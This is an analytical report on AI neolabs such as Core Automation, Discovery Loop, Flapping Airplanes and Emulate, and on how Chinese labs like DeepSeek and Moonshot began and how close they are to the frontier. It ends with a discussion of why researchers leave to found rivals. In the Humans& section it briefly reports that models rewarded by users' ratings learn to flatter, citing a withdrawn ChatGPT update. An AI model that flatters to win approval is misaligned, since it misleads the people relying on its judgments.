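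Former Google researchers who had not written the paper were important to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google Brain, and Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah had worked there before they joined OpenAI and later founded Anthropic. Sutskever and Amodei left Google before the transformer existed, so they brought experience with large neural networks rather than the design itself. Sutskever also knew several of the paper's authors from his time at Google, which may be one reason he saw the paper's importance so early.

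A paper also leaves out some of the practical knowledge needed to make its idea work. The transformer was only about as good as older networks until Shazeer rewrote the code, and Uszkoreit said that ideas like this one need a few experienced "magicians" before they show promise. Google's release of working code passed on much of that skill. Knowing how to keep thousands of chips training one model for months, or which of a hundred failed experiments not to repeat, is harder to pass on, and labs now publish much less of this knowledge. OpenAI disclosed neither the size nor the design of GPT-4 in 2023. The same year, Google began to hold papers back until it had used the results in products, and DeepMind later introduced a six-month delay for papers it considered strategically important. Competitors could learn about the transformer from a published paper in 2017, but an equivalent idea today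 may reach them only when they hire someone who knows it or when that person leaves to start a company.

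## What are the neolabs of 2025 and 2026 trying to do?

In 2026 Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to build models that keep learning, three DeepMind researchers left to simulate worlds, and Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to automate experiments. Journalists call their companies neolabs. Most of the founders claim to be pursuing something the large labs have neglected, but even if their plans worked, only some of the companies would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

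### The word and whom it covers

Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis* credits the word "neolab" to the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo and says the investor Deedy Das helped spread it. Palazzolo's publication, the technology news site The Information, used it in November 2025 for new labs that hope to use approaches they say OpenAI and Anthropic may have overlooked. Its first examples were Humans&, the agent startup Isara, and a lab co-founded by Richard Socher of the search company You.com.

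Other writers define neolabs differently, so counts vary a lot. Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal, whose article Low (2026) republished as *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*, described them as startups that put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. Radical Ventures includes companies founded by professors. Radical lists more than 40 neolabs, while the venture firm Leonis Capital lists 119, most of them without revenue, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of the Leonis report.

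A neolab doesn't have to be a spinout. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) describes a lab started by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin. Not every new AI company is a neolab, either. Latent Space uses "agent lab" for companies that build agents without training a leading language model themselves.

### Have the large labs narrowed their research?

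The founders argue that commercial goals leave researchers at large labs less freedom to explore, especially outside language models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026). A company that earns billions from language models has an incentive to keep improving them, because it can be fairly confident that a better one will sell. An unfamiliar method may take years and then fail, and any chips it uses are unavailable for the next release. GV's *Better Wings* calls the result a "scale orthodoxy", the belief that more compute and more data are enough. GV has a financial interest in this criticism because it has invested in one of the neolabs. It is also the venture arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet is funding alternatives to Google's own approach.

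Tworek gives the most direct testimony. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports him saying that the fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible at OpenAI. In The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, he says only that it was no longer a priority. The milder version is easier to believe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so 2% of that would have paid for $100 million of speculative work, as much as Tworek's new company raised in its first round. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share such work got.

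The neolabs' own histories count against the stronger version. DeepMind employed the founders of Emulate to build simulated worlds and a founder of Periodic Labs to search for new materials. The founders of Ricursive Intelligence developed their approach to chip design at Google. Google also demonstrated a diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, although Radical Ventures offers such models as a direction that large labs are unlikely to pursue. Diffusion language models start with a rough version of a whole passage and refine all of it in several steps, whereas ordinary models write one token after another. The large labs evidently do start projects like these, but they may not give them enough people and chips once language models are selling well.

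Clark reported in January 2026 that many top researchers thought models like ChatGPT and Claude had hit a dead end, though the companies behind them disputed this. That claim has held up as poorly as Ilya Sutskever's similar one. Several neolabs are betting on the narrower idea that a different method would get the same results with far less data or computing.

### Automating AI research and other science

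Core Automation, Tworek's company, wants to replace both the learning algorithms and the transformer. Current models stop learning when training ends. A chatbot can reread what a user wrote earlier, but its parameters stay the same. Tworek wants a model that updates its parameters as it gains experience and needs 100 times less data. One well-known obstacle is that a neural network trained on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before.

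Core Automation also uses AI agents in its own research to read papers, set up experiments, evaluate the results and fix errors, according to Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk*. The established labs do this too, with more chips, so automation alone gives Core Automation no advantage. It needs its new algorithms to work before a larger lab adopts something similar. Its researchers may also struggle to keep up with the agents. In an interview for AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, Tworek discussed agents that produce more ideas than people can deal with by hand.

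Tworek initially sought to raise $500 million to $1 billion. He closed a first round of $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, with Nvidia among the investors, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. Axios (2026) found an August filing for up to $500 million more, and reported that the company had hired from DeepMind and Anthropic. Core Automation had no product in May 2026 and appears not to have published any tests of its new algorithms.

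Discovery Loop has a similar idea and much better-known founders. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat designed much of the software that lets Google spread work over thousands of computers. Quoc Le was a founding member of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals was a senior researcher at DeepMind. Kumar (2026) reports in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* that the founders plan to run thousands of experiments at once and automate the whole loop, from choosing an experiment to acting on its result. They are also interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps create more powerful AI with little or no human involvement.

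Machine learning is a convenient place to start because the experiments are computer programs. An agent can change a training program, run it and measure the outcome without touching any equipment. Dean expects automation to bring better experiments as well as more of them. It seems likely to increase the number of experiments, but their quality will depend on whether the agents can tell a promising result from a lucky one.

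In December 2026 Discovery Loop closed a $1.2 billion seed round, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet took part, which suggests the founders left on good terms. The company had 43 people and said it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure. That count doesn't show whether the gains were large or almost nonexistent. Discovery Loop has shared early results with a few companies but has not yet released anything the public can test.

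Periodic Labs wants to run this kind of loop in the physical world. Liam Fedus, who came from OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials research at DeepMind, launched the company in September 2025 with $300 million. In an autonomous laboratory, a model proposes a material and a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments measure the result. The model then learns from the measurements, including those from failed attempts, which scientists seldom publish. This gives Periodic data that rivals can't copy from the internet. But the process is slow, because heating a sample can take hours, while a software experiment takes minutes.

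Cubuk's earlier work shows how hard it is to judge success in materials discovery. In 2023 his team at DeepMind predicted about 380,000 stable crystals that nobody had made. In a related project, researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made about 40 predicted compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reviewed the measurements and argued that none of the compounds was both new and correctly identified. Periodic will probably face the same healthy scrutiny, because outside laboratories can check a claimed material by making it again.

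The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who led a team on scientific reasoning at Anthropic, and Harsh Mehta left the company in December 2025 to start Mirendil and apply AI to fields such as biology and materials science. They were then negotiating for $175 million and raised $200 million in June 2026. Anthropic sells Claude to scientists too, so Mirendil has to offer them something that a general model does not.

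### Open weights from an American lab

Reflection AI fits The Information's definition poorly, because it is not betting on a neglected method. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded it in 2024 and first worked on coding agents. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation to train a large open-weight model by fairly standard means. They thought the leading American labs had left this part of the market to Chinese companies. Palazzolo reports in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia contributed $800 million. Anyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it, so Nvidia could gain even if Reflection earns little.

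Reflection aims to lead in open models, so anyone can see whether it has succeeded. Since July 2026, the lead among open-weight models from outside China has probably passed from Thinking Machines to Mistral and then to Amazon. Reflection has not yet taken the lead it raised money to win, and it faces more competition than it did in 2025.

### Learning from less data

Flapping Airplanes fails the departure test because none of its founders came from an established lab. Ben Spector took leave from a Stanford doctorate in computing to start the company, his brother Asher had recently finished a Stanford doctorate in statistics, and Aidan Smith was a 21-year-old Thiel Fellow, paid to skip college and pursue his own projects. The company mostly hires people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a trading firm. In January 2026 it had 11 employees, including an 18-year-old still in high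 school. It does have ties to the older labs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, advises it, and Dean invested in it while he was still at Google.

Flapping Airplanes estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data to learn than current models do. The lower end looks about right for language, since a person might hear 200 million words by the age of 20, while Thinking Machines' Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens, roughly 200,000 times as many. But people also learn by seeing and touching things, and including the amount of visual data that Yann LeCun estimates a small child takes in would remove most of the difference. People may also be born with some of the learning already done through evolution.

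Flapping Airplanes is considering changes to the basics of training. Today a lab chooses a loss function, which turns a model's mistakes into a single number, and then uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that number. The company is looking at new loss functions and might abandon gradient descent altogether. Researchers have proposed replacements for gradient descent for decades, but none has worked as well for large networks, so a new one is unlikely to succeed.

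A second project is more modest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. In 2024, Ben Spector and his Stanford colleagues published ThunderKittens, a free tool for writing fast chip code. In their tests, it ran the part of the attention calculation needed for training 10–40% faster than the best alternatives. These results are good evidence that Spector can get more out of a chip, but they have little bearing on learning from less data.

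Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in January 2026 and $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October. At the time of the second round, it had no product on sale and no public results on data efficiency.

### Simulated worlds, collaboration and chips

Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball, all from DeepMind's world-model team, founded Emulate in Britain in August 2026. Parker-Holder was a principal researcher on Genie 3, which turns a written description into a 3D scene a user can move around in. Genie generates each frame of video from the previous frames and the user's latest action. LeCun's AMI Labs avoids predicting every pixel, but when a system draws its worlds in full, a person can play in them and a robot's camera software can train on them. In 2025 Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, which is too short for practising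 many useful jobs.

Genie 3 belongs to Google, so Emulate has to build its own world model. In September it was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). The Financial Times put the pre-money valuation at $3.7 billion and Bloomberg at $3 billion. Other world-model startups include World Labs, run by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, and two newer companies with founders from Nvidia and DeepMind, according to The Information.

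Humans& is trying to build AI that helps people work together. Eric Zelikman, formerly of xAI, leads the company, and the team includes people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Humans& startup reflects rise of elite AI neolabs* reported that the company was in talks to raise $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. In January 2026 it raised $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation.

The company told investors that it had a new way of training models, and TechCentral.ie reports that it is exploring reinforcement learning. The hard part will be choosing a reward. Zelikman is known for a 2022 method in which a model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the attempts that reach the right answer. That works for arithmetic, but there is no known answer to check against when judging whether a model helped five colleagues make a good decision. Using the colleagues' own ratings as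 the reward is risky because models learn to flatter, which is why OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked at Google and Anthropic, founded Ricursive Intelligence to apply AI to chip design. The company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026. The founders left to become a neutral supplier to chipmakers, and research freedom had little to do with it. Chipmakers would have to share their designs with whoever supplied the tool, and they are more likely to trust a neutral company than a competitor such as Google.

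Ricursive's two founders led the Google project later called AlphaChip, which uses reinforcement learning to arrange the blocks of a chip. They reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human engineers. Google has used the system on several generations of its AI chips, but other specialists found in their own tests that existing software did as well or better. Google replied that the critics had not trained the system beforehand and had used too little compute. Customers could settle much of this dispute by running Ricursive's tools alongside the ones they already own.

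### Which neolabs compete at the frontier?

The table sorts the companies by what success would produce. None of them has yet shown a model near the frontier.

| Company | Where the leading founders came from | Latest known funding | Would success make it a rival to the frontier labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | DeepMind | $2 billion | Yes, by standard methods |
| Core Automation | OpenAI | $100 million, seeking up to $500 million more | Yes, by a new method |
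| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI | $480 million | Possibly, if its models prove general enough |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion | Possibly, if it automates AI research first |
| Flapping Airplanes | Stanford | $1 billion | Possibly, but it plans to sell its technology to other companies |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, DeepMind | $300 million | No, physical science |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | $200 million | No, mainly biology and materials |
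| Emulate | DeepMind | Up to $700 million under discussion | No, simulated worlds |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Google, Anthropic | $300 million | No, chip design |

Companies that build on other labs' models are a separate group. The coding companies Cursor and Cognition, for example, grew by building products around models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They depend on the frontier labs for models and benefit when those models improve. A company with a specialised aim can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Core Automation cannot rely on fine-tuning for long if it is serious about replacing the transformer.

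Sceptics doubt that most neolabs will matter even if their research goes fairly well. Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, told Clark that the vast majority would end up with something "just incrementally better", and that such companies don't matter. Being only incrementally better is a serious problem for Reflection, whose users can switch to another free model in an afternoon. It is less of a problem for Ricursive, because a chipmaker would pay for a layout that used a few per cent less power.

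*The AI Neolab Wild West*, from another venture firm, NEA, argues that even a big advance may not stay exclusive. It says developers of open-weight models have reproduced every architectural advance of the last three years, including mixture-of-experts designs. NEA expects data that nobody else can collect to hold its value for longer, which favours Periodic's laboratory records over a new algorithm. Some of the advances NEA cites date from a time when labs published more, so a neolab that kept its method secret might stay ahead for longer than they suggest.

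Asher Spector has an answer to Garg, at least for chips. He told Bloomberg that getting 10% more performance out of each one would be "tremendously economically valuable". He is surely right, since companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them. But most of that value would go to the chips' owners. Flapping Airplanes owns few chips compared with Google or Microsoft, so it would have to sell its improvement to the companies it set out to outdo.

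## Did China's leading labs also begin with departures?

AI companies with no founders from an established lab are common in China, even among those with the best models. Of the five best-known independent developers there, only MiniMax and StepFun began with executives leaving a large technology company. Zhipu came out of a university, Moonshot AI's founder already had a startup, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Among American neolabs, Flapping Airplanes is unusual because none of its founders came from an established lab.

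### Five origins

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was founded in 2019 by members of computer scientist Tang Jie's research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT, the group and the company released GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters that other researchers could download.

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, had studied with Tang as an undergraduate. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google Brain and Meta. In 2019 he was a lead author of Transformer-XL, which lets a transformer use longer texts by carrying over information from earlier passages. His co-authors included Quoc Le, now a founder of Discovery Loop. Yang had also co-founded Recurrent AI, which analyses sales conversations, in 2016. Some of its investors began arbitration against him in 2024 over the way he had started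 Moonshot, but later withdrew it. Yang had ties to American labs, but they were several years old and he did not go straight from Google to Moonshot, so Moonshot fails the departure test.

Yan Junjie was a vice president of SenseTime before he founded MiniMax in late 2021 with several colleagues. Jiang Daxin left a senior research post at Microsoft to found StepFun in 2023. Both companies began with departures, though neither SenseTime nor Microsoft was a frontier lab in language models. SenseTime was best known for facial recognition, and Microsoft got its best models from OpenAI. Yan and Jiang probably brought more experience of running large engineering teams than knowledge of how to train a model like GPT-4.

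| Company | Founded | Where the leading founders came from | Tests passed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | Tsinghua University | Training |
| MiniMax | 2021 | SenseTime | Departure, training |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Recurrent AI, their own startup | Training, frontier (near) |
| StepFun | 2023 | Microsoft | Departure, training |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Training, frontier (near, with its best releases) |

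Of the five companies, the two founded by researchers who left established labs are not the two that have come closest to the frontier. Five companies are too few to show that such departures are a disadvantage, but they show that a lab can get close to the frontier without one.

### Founders who left in 2026

Departures became more common in China once it had large labs to leave. Junyang Lin led Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, until March 2026. In August he announced Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai, which plans to build agents that work in both software and physical machines. The venture firms Gaorong and HSG led the first round, and Tencent also invested. Dina (2026), in *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*, identified another investor that most coverage missed, a fund of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) that the Shanghai government finances entirely.

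凤凰网, a Chinese news site relaying a Bloomberg report, connected Lin's exit with doubts inside Alibaba about open releases, which Lin had always favoured. The connection is plausible, but DoNews reported that Alibaba's chief executive said within a day or so of Lin's announcement that the company would keep its open-source strategy. Alibaba later let developers customise Qwen 3.8-Max, its largest model at the time. If there was a dispute over openness, Lin's side seems to have got at least part of what it wanted after he left.

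ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has produced many more founders. Huxiu's *离开字节的人* (2026) verified 36 of them, including 12 who had left or started a company since the start of 2026. Most of them make AI video, agents, coding tools or hardware. Wang Changhu, for example, ran computer vision at ByteDance's AI Lab and now runs the company behind the video generator PixVerse.

Huxiu's *字节掘金者* (2026) gives a looser count of 70 to 80 since January 2023, with about 18 billion yuan (roughly $2.6 billion) raised in total, less than Reflection AI and Discovery Loop have raised between them. It also reports that a director leaving ByteDance could expect about $2 million in a first round, down from at least $4 million a year earlier. Training a frontier model costs more than that, which may be one reason so many of these founders build applications instead.

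Senior researchers can raise more money. 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relayed a report that Zhou Chang, a technical leader in ByteDance's Seed research division, had left to start a physical AI company with money from leading dollar funds. Five days earlier, someone close to ByteDance had denied that he had left. Huang Wenhao, who ran model evaluation at Seed, also left and may start a company, according to 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026). He had already co-founded the model developer 01.AI in 2023 and left it for ByteDance a year later.

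The best-known people to leave DeepSeek have joined bigger companies. Guo Daya, a lead researcher on its R1 model, went to ByteDance, where his pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, according to a Chinese outlet's unnamed sources cited by Wang (2026) in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*. Luo Fuli left to lead the MiMo models at the phone maker Xiaomi. So far, no one who left DeepSeek appears to have founded a prominent rival lab. But in October 2026 DeepSeek agreed to lead the seed round of Winverse AI, a robotics company founded by the former Tencent scientist Hu Han, according to Constantin (2026) in *DeepSeek to back ex-Tencent scientist’s $400mn robot AI lab*.

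Some founders still come from universities, too. Tsinghua professor Jifeng Dai founded Naive AI in February 2026, and the company soon raised $400 million and was worth more than $1.4 billion, according to The Information's *A Tsinghua Professor’s Stealth LLM Startup Hits $1.4 Billion Valuation*. Dai had previously worked at SenseTime and Microsoft's Beijing research lab, so the distinction between university and industry founders is not very sharp.

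Semafor reports that Beijing also restricts foreign travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, as it does for nuclear scientists. The restrictions make it harder to leave for an American lab, but they shouldn't stop anyone from founding a company in Shanghai with the city government's money.

### How close they are

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest Chinese model with published weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time. At its launch on 23 October 2026, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had scored this well against the frontier before.

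Later that month, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, which puts Kimi 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Neither version is obviously the right one, but such a large change probably means Kimi is stronger on some kinds of work than others.

Results from real use support the same conclusion. Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a point below Opus 5.5. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported that it came first among open-weight models on Agent Arena and only 13th overall. Agent Arena tracks signs of success and failure in people's actual sessions with agents, such as users confirming that a task is done, complaining, or correcting the model. Kimi's ranking is based on more than 17,500 such sessions.

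By Raschka's measure, Kimi was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release. Kimi's gap grew to 93 days by early December only because a month passed without a better open model. On the scale he uses, Kimi had 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, and that the capability gap is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions can leak into the training data. The private benchmarks are therefore probably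 the better guide to general ability, though there are only eight of them.

These figures compare released models, and the closed labs may have had better ones in-house for months. "Near the frontier" is still a reasonable description of Moonshot, since the longest of these gaps is under a year. The description is more doubtful for DeepSeek, whose newest model was behind both Moonshot's Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo in October.

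### What DeepSeek had instead of a parent lab

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company getting close to the frontier without a team drawn from an established lab. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) recounts that Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares, and by 2021 it had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The United States restricted exports of such chips the following year. DeepSeek therefore started with computing power that few Chinese startups could buy, and with engineers who knew how to run it.

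Liang described his researchers in 2024 as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and said that nobody who worked on the company's second model had come back from abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) disputes part of this. It traces the careers of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and finds that, of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions and 49 had spent time at an American one. It also argues that the team was more experienced than people thought. The 31 researchers credited on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for those credited on a comparable OpenAI document.

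The domestic training is well supported, but the argument about experience is weaker. Zegart and Johnston relied on a publication database, which can mix up people who share a name. They list Liang himself among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although his known career is entirely in China, and they place another author at a children's hospital in Boston. Such errors would tend to inflate both foreign ties and citation counts. Citations also measure academic standing, which a researcher can have without ever having trained a large model. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution update covering 356 authors, the wholly Chinese share was 53.5%, almost unchanged.

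DeepSeek had some indirect links to an established lab. Guo, for instance, had interned at Microsoft Research Asia, and one of its scientists co-supervised his doctorate, according to Tech Buzz China (2026). That is good research training, but it is very different from hiring the people who built GPT-3.

Much of what DeepSeek needed had already been published. Its first language model, described in January 2024, largely followed the design of Meta's Llama, and its later ones use Google's mixture-of-experts approach. DeepSeek also developed methods of its own. One compresses the keys and values that a transformer stores for every earlier word, which cut the memory they take up by 93% compared with DeepSeek's previous model. Another reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above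 the group's average, so DeepSeek doesn't have to train a second large network to judge them.

Compute mattered more than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for its V3 model covers only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true compute cost closer to half a billion dollars, which would still be very little compared with the current budgets of OpenAI or Anthropic.

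Other labs' open weights mattered less at the start, because DeepSeek trained its main models from scratch. They mattered more to later companies. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3, and Thinking Machines borrowed from both. Published weights and methods make it a little easier to start a new lab without a parent lab.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three labs and favours tighter limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If the accusation is true, some of the labs' progress in catching up depended on copying a leading rival's model.

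### Catching up is easier than leading

A follower also saves a great deal by knowing what is possible. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said that reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length, but not exactly how. DeepSeek released R1 and published its method 130 days later, and Raschka finds that R1 was also 130 days behind the frontier. DeepSeek still had to work out the details, which was a real achievement, but it did not have to find out whether the idea was worth the money.

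The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed labs could pull further ahead by training on feedback from their users. DeepSeek and Moonshot have users too, but a lab that releases its weights doesn't get this feedback from people who run the model on their own machines.

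Not every Chinese lab kept up. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. Its Yi-34B model, which also used Llama's design, briefly topped a leaderboard of open models, but by early 2025 the company had stopped trying to train very large models. Access to the same published research was evidently not enough to keep up. ByteDance, which had far more money than DeepSeek, responded to DeepSeek's success by hiring Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher from Google, to run basic research. Its managers apparently still valued experience at an established lab.

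No Chinese lab has yet led the frontier overall, but it is hard to tell whether senior staff from established labs would have changed that. US export controls limit the chips Chinese labs can buy, and a lab short of chips would struggle to lead whoever worked there. DeepSeek's record is good evidence that a capable team with enough compute can get within months of the frontier without senior people from OpenAI or Google, once others have shown how to do it. It is much weaker evidence that such a team could have got there first.

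## Why do researchers leave to found a rival instead of changing course inside?

A researcher at OpenAI or Google already has the chips, data and colleagues that a new lab needs years and billions of dollars to assemble. Persuading management to change course looks much easier than starting a new lab, and in the best-documented cases the founders tried that first. Dario Amodei asked to report directly to OpenAI's board. Noam Shazeer pressed Google to release its chatbot, and Yann LeCun spent years at Meta arguing against relying on language models. Ilya Sutskever went furthest, by helping to dismiss Sam Altman.

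Sutskever had the votes on the board and still lost because the staff sided with Altman. A dissenter who wants to change a lab's course needs the agreement of whoever controls the budget and, in practice, of most of the people who would do the work, whereas starting a rival takes only a few investors and enough colleagues to fill a small company.

### The reasons on record

The table gives the main reason that the founders of each of fifteen spinouts have offered for leaving. "No known rebuttal" means only that the parent lab is not known to have contradicted the founders in public.

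| Spinout (parent lab) | Main reason | When the founders gave it | Does the parent lab dispute it? | Does later conduct fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (OpenAI) | Trust in leadership, safety | Research focus at the time, trust later | No known rebuttal | Mostly: its structure limits investors' power |
| Safe Superintelligence (OpenAI) | Safety before products | A month after Sutskever left | In part: OpenAI's inquiry found that safety did not cause the 2023 crisis | Partly: no products, but no published safety work either |
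| Thinking Machines (OpenAI) | Own exploration, then openness | Openness five months after Murati left | No known rebuttal | Yes: open weights and a fine-tuning service |
| Mistral (DeepMind, Meta) | Openness, European control | At the time, to investors | No known rebuttal | Mostly: open weights, European data centres |
| Reflection AI (DeepMind) | Openness | In 2025, after starting with coding agents | No known rebuttal | Not yet: no leading open model |
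| AMI Labs (Meta) | Research direction | For years before leaving | Yes, in effect: Meta put more into language models | Yes: it works on world models |
| Ineffable Intelligence (DeepMind) | Research direction | At the time | No known rebuttal | Too early |
| Core Automation (OpenAI) | Research direction | At the time | No known rebuttal | Too early |
| Discovery Loop (Google) | Research direction | At the time | No: Alphabet invested | Too early |
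| Periodic Labs (OpenAI, DeepMind) | Research in physical science | At the time | No known rebuttal | Too early |
| Sakana AI (Google) | Research freedom | At the time | No known rebuttal | Mostly: it began with unusual methods |
| Character.AI (Google) | Slow products | Mostly later | Yes: Google said the chatbot fell short on safety and fairness | Yes, though Shazeer later returned to Google |
| Cohere (Google) | Slow products | Later | No known rebuttal | Yes: it sells models to businesses |
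| Adept (Google) | A specific product | At the time | No known rebuttal | Partly: two founders left within about a year |
| Ricursive (Google, Anthropic) | Control: independence from any chipmaker | At the time | No known rebuttal | Too early |

The founders of only two of the fifteen companies left mainly over safety or distrust of leadership, although one of the two, Anthropic, is worth far more than the other fourteen combined. The founders of six others left mainly to pursue a line of research.

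No founder in the table gave money as a reason for leaving. This is weak evidence that money didn't matter, because nobody asking investors for a billion dollars would give that reason. The financial incentive has also grown. Anthropic's founders could hardly have expected in 2021 to become billionaires, but a well-known researcher who leaves in 2026 can expect a billion-dollar valuation at the first funding round. However, Meta's huge pay packages were a safer choice for someone who wanted only money. Money is probably a better explanation for why so many people were willing to leave than for what they went on to build.

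### How far to believe the founders

When founders leave a lab, they tend to talk about what they want to build, and only years later about what made them unhappy. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he said he was confident that it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. A month later he announced a new company with that as its only goal. His memo accusing Altman of lying became public only through a lawsuit.

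Founders' early accounts of why they left are probably too friendly. New companies need to please investors and recruits, and until May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise not to criticise it. It is not known which of the founders in the table signed such a promise. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain in force and can stop a founder from describing the research that caused the disagreement. Later accounts may be too hostile, because by then the founders are competing with their old employer for customers and staff.

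The parent labs' silence is also weak evidence. Google, for example, sells computing power to Ineffable, and a company has little reason to argue in public with a customer.

Founders' later conduct is a better guide to their motives, but it often fits more than one. Thinking Machines may have published its models' weights because Mira Murati believes in openness, or because the models were not good enough to compete with closed ones. Sacrifices are more convincing evidence. Sutskever refused to sell his company to Meta and has gone without revenue. LeCun held his view of language models long before it could help him raise money, and while it was losing him influence at Meta. Reflection, by contrast, took up open weights only after a period building coding agents, so openness is unlikely to be why its founders left DeepMind.

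### A theory of disagreement

Economists have studied departures like these in other industries for decades, usually calling the new companies spinoffs. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) presents a theory in which employees leave because they disagree with management about what the firm should do.

Suppose a project would cost $1 billion and bring in $10 billion if it worked. The researcher proposing it puts the chance of success at 30%, and management puts it at 5%. Management expects to lose $0.5 billion (0.05 × $10 billion − $1 billion) and refuses. The researcher expects to gain $2 billion (0.3 × $10 billion − $1 billion). Both are acting sensibly given what they believe. Leaving makes sense for the researcher if the extra costs, such as forfeited shares and rebuilding tools the old lab already had, total less than $2 billion.

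The researcher's investors don't have to be as optimistic as the researcher. The project breaks even at a 10% chance of success, so an investor who gives it 15% still expects a $0.5 billion profit before those extra costs. A founder can also keep approaching investors until one agrees, whereas a researcher who stays at a large firm has only its management to ask.

Klepper and Thompson represent a firm's whole strategy as a number *x* and assume that there is a best value, *θ*, which nobody knows. The firm is worth *A* − (*θ* − *x*)², so its value falls faster the further *x* is from *θ*. Each manager receives imperfect information about *θ* and shares it with the others, and the firm sets *x* to a weighted average of their opinions. A manager leaves once the squared gap between the firm's strategy and the one he prefers reaches *k*, the cost of founding a firm.

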